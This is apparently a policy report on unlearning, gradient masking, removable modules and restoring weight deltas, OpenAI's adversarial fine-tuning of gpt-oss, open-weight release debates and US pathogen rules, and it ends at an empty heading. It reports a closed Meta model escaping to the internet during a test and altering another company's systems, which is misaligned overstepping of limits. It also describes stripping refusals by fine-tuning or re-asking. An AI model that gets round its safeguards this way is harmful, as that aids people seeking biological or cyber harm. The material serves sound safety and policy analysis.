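Filtering depends on labels that are often wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Deep Ignorance classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer who relaxes the filter to keep more of the harmless documents also trains the model on more hazardous ones.

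In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed controlling where in the network a model learns something. In ordinary training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error in predicting the training text. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient, which the program uses to adjust every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, that depends on the text. A zero blocks the gradient at that point in the network.

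Suppose a toy model has three weights and the developer reserves the third for hazardous knowledge. On a hazardous document, ordinary training would change the weights by (0.3, −0.2, 0.5). The mask (0, 0, 1) reduces this to (0, 0, 0.5), so only the reserved weight learns. Suppose that training ends with

F = (1.2, −0.7, 0.9)

The developer sets the reserved weight to zero and gets the safe model S = (1.2, −0.7, 0). The difference is

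D = F − S = (0, 0, 0.9)

Adding D to S restores the full model exactly. The developer chose before training which weights this delta would occupy.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues refined this into selective gradient masking, which treats training text in three ways:

- On text labelled hazardous, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- On text labelled safe, the program sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its prediction, and only the general weights change. This teaches the general part to work alone.
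- On text with no confident label, training proceeds normally and any weight may change.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

The method handles unlabelled hazardous text better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled hazardous text tends to change them more than the other weights, so the knowledge collects where the developer can remove it. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage fell as they increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million weights.

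In a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-weight model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 other internal units for biology. They compared this masking method with a narrow filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a broad one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the broad one. It made training on general knowledge 5 to 6% less efficient.

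They then fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Biology text needed to recover | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million tokens | 50 |
| Narrow filter | 85 million tokens | 325 |
| Broad filter | 92 million tokens | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens | 350 |

Masking was thus about as hard to reverse as filtering and seven times as hard as RMU. Recovery took roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the training set had contained, a far higher proportion than in Deep Ignorance. But the model was tiny, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well it predicted text, because models this small are too weak for tests of dangerous skills. They also expected masking, like filtering, to be vulnerable to hazardous text in the prompt.

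### Removable modules

The successor appeared in July 2026. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method GRAM. Instead of reserving existing weights, it adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer, beside the layer's main processing block. The output of that part of the layer is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

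where h_in is the input, E₁ is the main block and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if the part is switched on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1.

When the training text concerns virology, the main block and the virology module process it together. Training on this text always updates the module but updates the shared weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Blocking updates to the shared weights more often would isolate the subject better, but the model would learn it less well. On general text, training updates the shared weights and occasionally switches on a random module, so the model learns to work with or without it.

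In the main experiment the model had 800 million weights and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues scored the model on each subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict that subject equally well, with 1 meaning all of it. A removed subject never scores 0, because a model learns a good deal about any subject from general language.

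The clearest figures come from a smaller trial that used themes in children's stories as the subjects. GRAM scored 0.95 on themes it was meant to keep and had a general score of 0.94, while separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 on both. When one theme was switched on, GRAM scored 0.61 on another that was switched off, compared with 0.65 for filtering. On the real subjects, GRAM again came close to filtering, with one training run instead of five.

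When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, the scores for the removed subjects were 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and removal worked better in larger models. However, the researchers trained only one model of each type at the largest sizes.

GRAM has been tested less extensively against relearning than Deep Ignorance. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of the amount O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while a conventional unlearning method lost most of its effect. They called this a test against a limited adversary and expected more data or computing to restore part of the capability even in filtered models. They also had not tested the effect of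 later training a GRAM model to follow instructions, which could make the hazardous part harder to separate.

Ordinary LoRA adapters did almost as well as GRAM when loaded one at a time. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text only, then trained one adapter for each sensitive subject. Loading several adapters at once made the results worse, whereas GRAM's modules combined without loss, so four modules give sixteen possible versions of the model. A developer who needs only one restricted subject could therefore get most of the benefit from tools already in everyday use.

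### What a restoring delta adds to a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues published both filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone can subtract one from the other. The resulting delta has little practical use. Models trained separately from scratch differ in almost every weight, so the delta would be about as large as the unfiltered model, which anyone can already download.

A useful restoring delta for a filtered model comes from fine-tuning the model on the missing subject. If the base model was filtered well, the delta has to supply the hazardous knowledge itself, so whoever trains it must find that knowledge first.

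How much the file saves its recipient depends mainly on how hard the missing data is to get, since the computing costs only $50 to $100 in the published cases. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that good hazardous data is scarce, a language model file mostly saves the work of obtaining it, because the file provides the benefit of the data without the documents. For a genome or protein model whose missing data is public, the file saves little more than some processor time and the trouble of learning to fine-tune. A rule that treated both files alike would be too lax for the first or too strict for the second.

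The file may also provide a weaker capability than pretraining would have. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a subject after training can be less effective than including it from the start, and Roland and colleagues caution that small adapters may not have room for everything a model would learn in pretraining. A module from the developer's own training run would therefore be more valuable than an outsider's substitute.

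### Licensing the module, or losing it

In a separable model, the developer makes the hazardous delta deliberately, with its own data, and can test it on the exact base it will release. Each GRAM module in the 800-million-weight model has 49.2 million weights, or about 100 megabytes in a 16-bit format, compared with roughly 1.6 gigabytes for the base. Switching a module on needs no training. Roland and colleagues found that they could turn a module up gradually, from zero to full strength, and restore the model's ability in that subject to its normal level without affecting general performance.

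They proposed using this to give different customers different models. A developer would run one model on its own servers and switch on the virology module only for users with a legitimate need. Shilov and colleagues suggested something similar for medical research and defence against biological threats. Customers would get the model's answers but never its weights, and the developer could withdraw access at any time.

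Roland and colleagues also suggested removing the modules before an open-weight release. If the developer keeps them, they are as sensitive as the delta between a public unlearned model and its secret original. Sending them to vetted laboratories to run on their own machines would be even riskier, because they could leak from any of the laboratories and the developer cannot recall a copy. A licence can forbid sharing, but it would not prevent an unlicensed person from using a copy.

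A developer with no plans to serve vetted users can delete the module after training. Doing so gives up the main commercial attraction, but it still removes hazardous knowledge that a filter would have missed, because the module absorbed that knowledge during training.

O'Brien and colleagues mention an alternative that needs no hazardous weights. A company could serve a filtered model to everyone and let trusted users connect it to a restricted library of documents. This works because filtered models can use text supplied in the prompt, which is a weakness when a model is released openly. The company would then have to guard the library instead of a weight delta, and could use the access controls it already has for confidential documents.

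## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss and the argument over open-weight release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to learn what outsiders might do to it. This safety test produced hazardous deltas, and its results helped OpenAI decide to publish the base model.

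*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the test. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. But attackers can modify the released model, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of what they could make the model do.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

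The team worked with the larger of two gpt-oss models, which has 117 billion weights. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the model with OpenAI's best methods, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its higher-scoring behaviour more common.

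OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0% with little loss of general ability. OpenAI then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles from hacking competitions.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, its own strong closed model, and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

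Under OpenAI's internal safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

### What the fine-tuning achieved

The table shows how the fine-tuned biology version compared with the other models.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
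|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

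The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long written answers because it refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the team had added training data for that skill.

According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. The resulting delta therefore seems mainly to have unlocked ability that gpt-oss already had. This means less work for an attacker, since removing refusals is the easy part.

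OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology datasets. To see whether the halving had helped, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Once neither model refused requests, they scored about the same on biology. The halving evidently did little, though it was much milder than the filtering in Deep Ignorance. The team did not train gpt-oss on the removed documents, and acknowledged that doing so might have raised its scores further.

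Cybersecurity training improved gpt-oss very little. Its scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model failed every attempt without hints. Gpt-oss failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

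### Why OpenAI released it, and what reviewers could check

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two main safety reasons for releasing the models. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High capability, and on most biology tests at least one existing open-weight model already came close to gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests. OpenAI relied on their scores to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field, so these releases lowered the risk it attributed to its own.

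OpenAI showed its methods to three outside reviewers and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. One reviewer was METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI limited METR to suggestions that the company could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication.

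METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them. Outsiders can see that the altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but without the thresholds they cannot tell how far it was from High. The margin may have been small, because METR described o3 as close to High and noted that o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests.

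### The altered weights

OpenAI wrote in the model card that it was not releasing the adversarially fine-tuned versions. Wallace and colleagues wrote the same about the weights from their experiments, and they described the training only in general terms to avoid helping attackers. It is unclear from these statements whether OpenAI kept the altered weights, deleted them or let outside testers use them.

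Keeping the fine-tuned weights would let OpenAI repeat the comparison when better tests appear, but it would also leave the company with files that are more useful to an attacker than the public model. A thief would need to steal only the delta. The delta might not fit the public weights perfectly, because the fine-tuning started from a near-final version of gpt-oss, but it could still work.

Before running a similar test, a developer could make a short list of people who may use the altered weights and set a date for deleting them. This would take little effort.

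### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second safety reason was an argument about marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. The idea had become central to American policy a year earlier. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, studied open-weight models in 2024 at the request of President Biden's administration. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met all of these conditions:

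- The risk is greater with public weights than with a comparable model whose weights are private.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from less capable AI models.
- It goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and not restrict them for the time being. Its recommendation remains an influential argument for waiting, but it was based on the models and evidence of 2024. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for the study.

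NTIA saw that waiting for evidence could mean learning that a release was dangerous only after it happened, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. A test like OpenAI's partly solves this problem, because the developer can measure the effect of fine-tuning while it can still keep the weights private.

Comparing a new model only with existing ones can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that scores three points higher than the last on some test of dangerous skill. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they have raised the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and wanted developers to consider absolute risk too. NTIA likewise said that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

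### What a single delta adds

The same comparison works for a delta. The test is what people could do with the file that they could not do with the public base model, public data and a reasonable amount of money.

| Delta | What is already public | What the file adds |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between a public model and its public unlearned version | Both models | Nothing |
| Adapter that removes refusals from a popular model | The base model, the methods and often similar adapters | A little convenience |
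| Adapter that restores viral data to a filtered protein model | The base model and the data | Less than $100 of processor time, plus some skill |
| OpenAI's altered biology version of gpt-oss | The base model, part of the data and other models of similar ability | Possibly over $1 million of computing and expert data, but only a small gain in ability |
| Adapter trained on scarce expert data about a hazardous subject | The base model | The benefit of data that the user could not obtain |

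The cost of remaking a delta limits how many people can do it. Suppose only ten groups could afford the $1 million needed to make a delta, while 100,000 people could run the base model. Publishing the delta would give all 100,000 the capability. If remaking it costs $50, nearly all of them could have made it anyway. Few of the 100,000 will want to hurt anyone, but the publisher cannot choose who downloads the delta.

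OpenAI's test did not cover the sharing of deltas. METR noted that the review excluded cases where an organisation with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up, retrains gpt-oss heavily and then releases the new weights. A real attacker could start from weights that someone else had retrained for legitimate reasons, instead of paying for everything as the attacker in OpenAI's test had to.

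The answer also changes over time. OpenAI's altered cybersecurity version would probably add very little today, because much stronger open-weight models are available. A delta made from scarce data might keep its value for longer and could gain value if it also works on a better model from the same family.

### Arguments for open release

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes the practical benefits of open-weight models. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, and they can adapt it to their own tasks. The model is also a stable base to build on, because nobody else can change or withdraw their copy. These features appeal to hospitals, armed forces and small companies alike.

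Researchers also need weights, because they could not have run the unlearning and filtering experiments described so far with access only to a model's answers. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss's written reasoning to look acceptable, partly so that outsiders could study whether such reasoning helps detect misbehaviour.

Another argument for open weights is competition. An August 2026 industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) compared them with open-source software, which began as a challenge to companies that kept tight control of their code and now supports most of the internet and parts of the US military. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that the provider of a closed model will build only a few tools around it, while anyone can build them for an open one. The article opposes banning Chinese open-weight models, arguing that a ban would weaken the incentive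 to innovate and invite retaliation.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models. The article argues that he misunderstands how markets create value. Even if Ball is right, people who want frontier development to slow down could count that in favour of open weights.

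Most of these benefits depend on users being able to modify the model and share the result. For example, national language projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have built on models from the French company Mistral, according to the newsletter article *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Each modification produces a delta, so a broad rule against sharing deltas would take away much of what makes open weights useful, even if every base model stayed available.

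### Arguments against

A company can publish a private model later, but it cannot take back a model it has already published. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and repair safeguards, but it permanently loses those options if it releases the weights. NTIA gave the example of Mistral distributing Mixtral-8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

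The remaining safeguards are weak. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo the methods then available for making fine-tuned safeguards resist tampering. In AISI's 2026 cybersecurity tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

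Licences do not reliably prevent misuse of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that its refusals were gone. The argument about marginal risk depends on whether the answer was correct and better than what a search engine would have found, and the test does not establish either.

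MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail a safety assessment. The usual objection is that copies spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that a ban can reach both. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

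This argument is stronger for large models than for deltas. People can send an adapter by email, so it may never appear on a hosting site. Recipients still need the base model and a machine to run it, but OpenAI compressed the larger gpt-oss model to fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor. A ban would make dangerous files harder to find and keep respectable companies away from them. That would deter casual misusers but probably not a well-organised group.

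A ban on publishing weights would also affect countries that have no leading developer. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks whether governments could implement a ban and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the technology it relies on. But open weights don't guarantee independence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China gives models away to sell the technology around them and make customers dependent on it. In the United States, a ban would also face free-speech objections.

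### Release in stages

On 30 July 2025, six days before gpt-oss came out, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a compromise in which developers would open a model only as far as they could demonstrate its safety. Most models would remain freely available. A model that crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would be available only to approved researchers, as some genetic databases are now. Others could experiment with it on a controlled system without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

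They saw OpenAI's decision to delay gpt-oss for further safety testing as a possible precedent, but objected that OpenAI was applying its own rules with no outside oversight. They also noted that under any such scheme, one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing. Without common standards, the strictest developers give up the benefits of openness and the public gets little extra protection.

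AISI also recommended that developers release models in stages and monitor how people use them at each stage. It suggested that developers who find a problem after publication withdraw the download and offer a safer replacement. This slows the spread of the dangerous version, but if the replacement is an unlearned copy, anyone who saved the original can still share the delta between the two.

Staged release works best if the developer can predict what others will do with the weights, because the developer cannot undo publication, only the stages before it. AISI therefore considered testing a model with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before any open-weight release. Monitoring how customers use a closed version would not reveal what the model can do after someone retrains it.

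China may be moving towards its own version of this. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy that would let developers release basic models freely, require a security review for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive ones in the country. In October 2026, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described China's new draft export controls as a potential shift in its attitude to open weights.

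### Open-weight models in late 2026

A Chinese retreat would matter a great deal, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says Chinese laboratories have led the field since 2025.

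AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks. On a simulated attack against a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, at an estimated $46 per run instead of $85. AISI had not fine-tuned the open models or otherwise tried to maximize their performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

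In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cybersecurity capability that AISI had measured. If open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, they would reach that level between August and November, but AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether this would happen. If they do catch up, a new release's marginal risk over existing open models will look small even when its capabilities are much more dangerous than those of 2025 models.

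The US government now reviews the most advanced models before release, under a nominally voluntary programme. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. MacCarthy understood the exemption to cover Chinese open-weight models too. The White House had no plans to publish the rules, so outsiders cannot easily check who is right.

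MacCarthy considers the exemption indefensible and points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. If the reports are correct, Meta could avoid the government's review by publishing the weights, which it could not later withdraw.

Developers therefore largely decide for themselves whether to run a worst-case test, and it is unclear how many have followed OpenAI's example. The newsletter article on sovereign AI quotes an assessment, apparently of a Meta model, that it "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Somebody had evidently considered the risks of publishing the weights, but one cannot tell from the quotation whether they fine-tuned the model to assess those risks. Proud and Fram's retraining experiments at Reflection,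 an American developer of open-weight models, tested removal methods, not whether a particular model was safe to release.

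## Pathogen research rules on weakened strains and genetic material

The United States has regulated dangerous pathogens for decades, and its rules cover a case much like unlearning. A laboratory weakens a dangerous organism, other laboratories want to use the safer version freely, and someone could later undo the change. Some rules control the organism, some the genetic material that makes it dangerous, and others the experiment. A government regulating weight deltas would have to choose among similar targets.

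### The weakened-strain exclusion

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat to human, animal or plant health, such as Ebola virus, ricin and the bacterium that causes plague. The rules on possessing, using and transferring them are legally binding regardless of who funds the work. A genetically modified select agent normally remains a select agent, even if the modification weakened it.

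Under 42 CFR 73.3 (eCFR, *HHS select agents and toxins*), the health secretary can exclude an attenuated (weakened) strain from the select agent rules if a laboratory applies in writing with scientific evidence that the strain does not pose a severe threat. The exclusion ends after "any manipulation that restores or enhances its virulence or toxic activity", and the resulting organism is a select agent again. This clause has no exception for accidental or well-intentioned changes. The matching rule on animal diseases, in eCFR's *VS select agents and toxins*, uses the same words.

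The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the human-disease side of the programme. Smith, Gangadharam and colleagues, in *Review of Requests to Exclude Attenuated Strains of Select Agents*, counted 79 exclusion requests between 2003 and 2017. The CDC approved 60 of them, for 50 strains and 10 toxins. It most often refused requests because there was too little evidence that the strain or toxin was weaker. Universities made 80% of the requests but were only about a third of the registered institutions. Many researchers seem to prefer a safer version when it comes with less regulation.

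A committee of government scientists advises on each request. It considers whether the strain has a history of not causing severe disease, which mutations explain its weakness, how it performs in animal tests, and how often it reverts to full virulence on its own. It also considers how hard it would be to engineer the virulence back. The CDC excludes all plague strains that lack one plasmid, a separate ring of DNA, because that loss is irreversible. According to a Federal Register notice, a vaccine strain of Junín virus, which causes Argentine haemorrhagic fever, was excluded because agricultural workers in Argentina had used the vaccine safely for years.

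A laboratory may treat a select agent as harmless after inactivating it with a validated procedure and confirming that nothing viable remains. The laboratory can validate the procedure on a substitute strain, but it must also validate it on any strains that are more resistant.

### Controls on genes

The restoration clause covers the restored organism. It does not cover the piece of DNA that someone would use to restore it.

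Other select agent rules control some genetic material itself. They cover DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. They also cover DNA or RNA that encodes the toxic form of a listed toxin, if a cell or a test-tube system could make the toxin from it. The rules have no similar entry for a single virulence gene from a bacterium, so a laboratory could hold such a gene without falling under them, even if adding it to an excluded strain would bring the strain back under control.

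The list also includes any virus made by deliberately adding virulence factors from the original SARS virus to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. SARS-CoV-2 itself is not a select agent.

Export law goes further. Entry 1C353 on the Commerce Department's control list covers genetic elements, such as genomes and plasmids, as well as modified organisms. According to *Genetic Elements & Genetically-modified Organisms*, a compliance page at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, the entry includes any gene specific to a listed virus, but includes a gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus only if the gene or its products are a significant health hazard or "could endow or enhance pathogenicity". MIT's *Biological Plant Pathogens Quick Guide* explains that this phrase means inserting the sequence into another organism would probably make that organism more useful for deliberately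 causing disease.

For viruses, whether the rule applies to a gene depends only on the gene's origin. This test is easy to apply, but it also covers harmless genes. For bacteria and fungi, the rule depends on the gene's effect, so exporters need a scientific judgement before they know whether it applies.

The department has since clarified that the entry covers more than active genes. After a 2017 meeting of the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate such controls, a Federal Register rule stated that a killed organism counts as a genetic element if its nucleic acids are recoverable. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) added the proteins made from listed viruses' genes.

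### Dual-use research under the 2024 policy

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm. The government issued policies on it in 2012 and 2014, added guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017, and combined them in a single policy in May 2024.

The 2024 policy had two categories. Category 1 covered research on select agents and certain other dangerous pathogens if it was likely to produce one of nine outcomes. These included making a pathogen more transmissible or harder to detect, helping it resist treatment, and giving virulence to an organism that had none. Category 2 covered research on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Its outcomes were making a pathogen spread more easily among people, cause worse disease, or better evade immunity, and re-creating an extinct pandemic pathogen.

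The lead researcher first decided whether a project might fall into either category. A committee at the researcher's institution then assessed the risks and benefits and helped write a plan to reduce the risks, which the funding agency had to approve. United States Government guidance added a review by a department-level panel for Category 2. The plan also covered publication, for example by limiting the technical detail in a paper. The guidance was voluntary for computational models.

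### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly research that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order also called for a strategy on research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

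The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The policy drops the lists of agents and sets out seven outcomes that apply to any biological agent, including greater harm, resistance to treatment, easier spread, a changed range of hosts and the re-creation of an extinct agent. It bars federal funding for research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that merely could produce one may go ahead if reviewers conclude that it does not fall under this ban.

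The lead researcher must attest in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyses the risks and benefits. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is outside the policy. A researcher whose project unexpectedly becomes prohibited must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The researcher and the institution can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding for failing to recognise and report such research.

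The policy leaves publication mostly to journals, which "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts. A project's risk plan may require the researchers to warn a journal before they submit a paper.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) highlights a new interagency group on AI and biology. The group's task is to monitor developments, and the policy gives it no power to stop a project.

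The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already flagged as possible gain-of-function research would stay paused until NIH had its own detailed requirements. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still had the matter on its watchlist in late November.

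### Applying the rules to models

An unlearned model resembles a weakened strain, and the hazardous original resembles the strain before it was weakened. A delta that restores the hazardous capability could correspond to either the manipulation that restores virulence or the gene that someone would insert.

| Pathogen rule | What it controls | Closest equivalent for models |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration clause | An excluded strain with its virulence restored | An unlearned model after someone adds a restoring delta, but not the delta alone |
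| Coronavirus combination | An unlisted virus with a dangerous part added | An ordinary public model merged with a hazardous adapter |
| 1C353, viruses | Any gene specific to a listed virus | Any delta computed from a restricted model, whatever its effect |
| 1C353, bacteria and fungi | A gene that is hazardous or could make a recipient more dangerous | Any delta that could give a model a hazardous capability |
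| Dual-use oversight | A planned experiment | A project that trains a restoring delta |

If a government copied only the restoration clause, someone who merged a restoring adapter into an unlearned model would possess a controlled model, but the website that supplied the adapter would have broken no rule. A rule like 1C353 would cover the adapter too. However, 1C353 is an export rule, so it does not regulate domestic possession.

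The CDC's criteria would be a good starting point for judging unlearned models. Most unlearned models published so far would probably fail, because a little retraining restores the capability. Some regain it when their weights are compressed to 4 bits, much like a weakened strain that reverts on its own. Models trained on filtered data are better candidates, but they may also fail if the data that was filtered out is public.

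The CDC's method of comparing a weakened strain with a harmless relative would also transfer well to AI models. Smith and colleagues describe a weakened bacterium that was no more dangerous to hamsters than a relative outside the select agent list. A developer could likewise compare an unlearned model with a similar one that never trained on the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues have already published filtered and unfiltered models that would allow this sort of comparison.

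The phrase "any manipulation" would cause trouble, however, because someone who compresses an unlearned model to run it on a laptop might restore the capability without knowing it. Unlike laboratories that work with attenuated strains, people who download models often don't know what they have. A restoration clause for models would need to require knowledge or intent, or at least give users a way to check.

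An exclusion is also worth seeking only if the original is regulated. Laboratories apply for one because they would otherwise have to follow the full select agent rules. A developer who may legally publish the hazardous original has no reason to apply for permission to publish a safer version.

### An institutional committee for unlearning research

The committees that review pathogen research could also review projects that make restoring deltas. They would need members who understand machine learning, since the 2026 policy requires only expertise in the life sciences. But much of what they already ask for would also apply to these projects. The policy suggests cybersecurity, access restrictions, controls on technology transfers and advance notice to journals. A team that fine-tunes a model to test its safeguards could include the same measures in a plan for the altered weights.

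Committees could approve experiments with little review if they use harmless stand-ins for hazardous capabilities, such as removing a model's ability to program in Perl. This would encourage researchers to choose the safer material by reducing their paperwork, as the strain exclusion does.

The pathogen policy does not currently require such a review. A federally funded laboratory could train an adapter to restore the viral knowledge left out of the genome model Evo 2, and the policy would not prohibit this unless a listed foreign entity was involved. The laboratory would need to consider the policy only when it proposed to make a virus the model had designed.

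### Where the comparison breaks down

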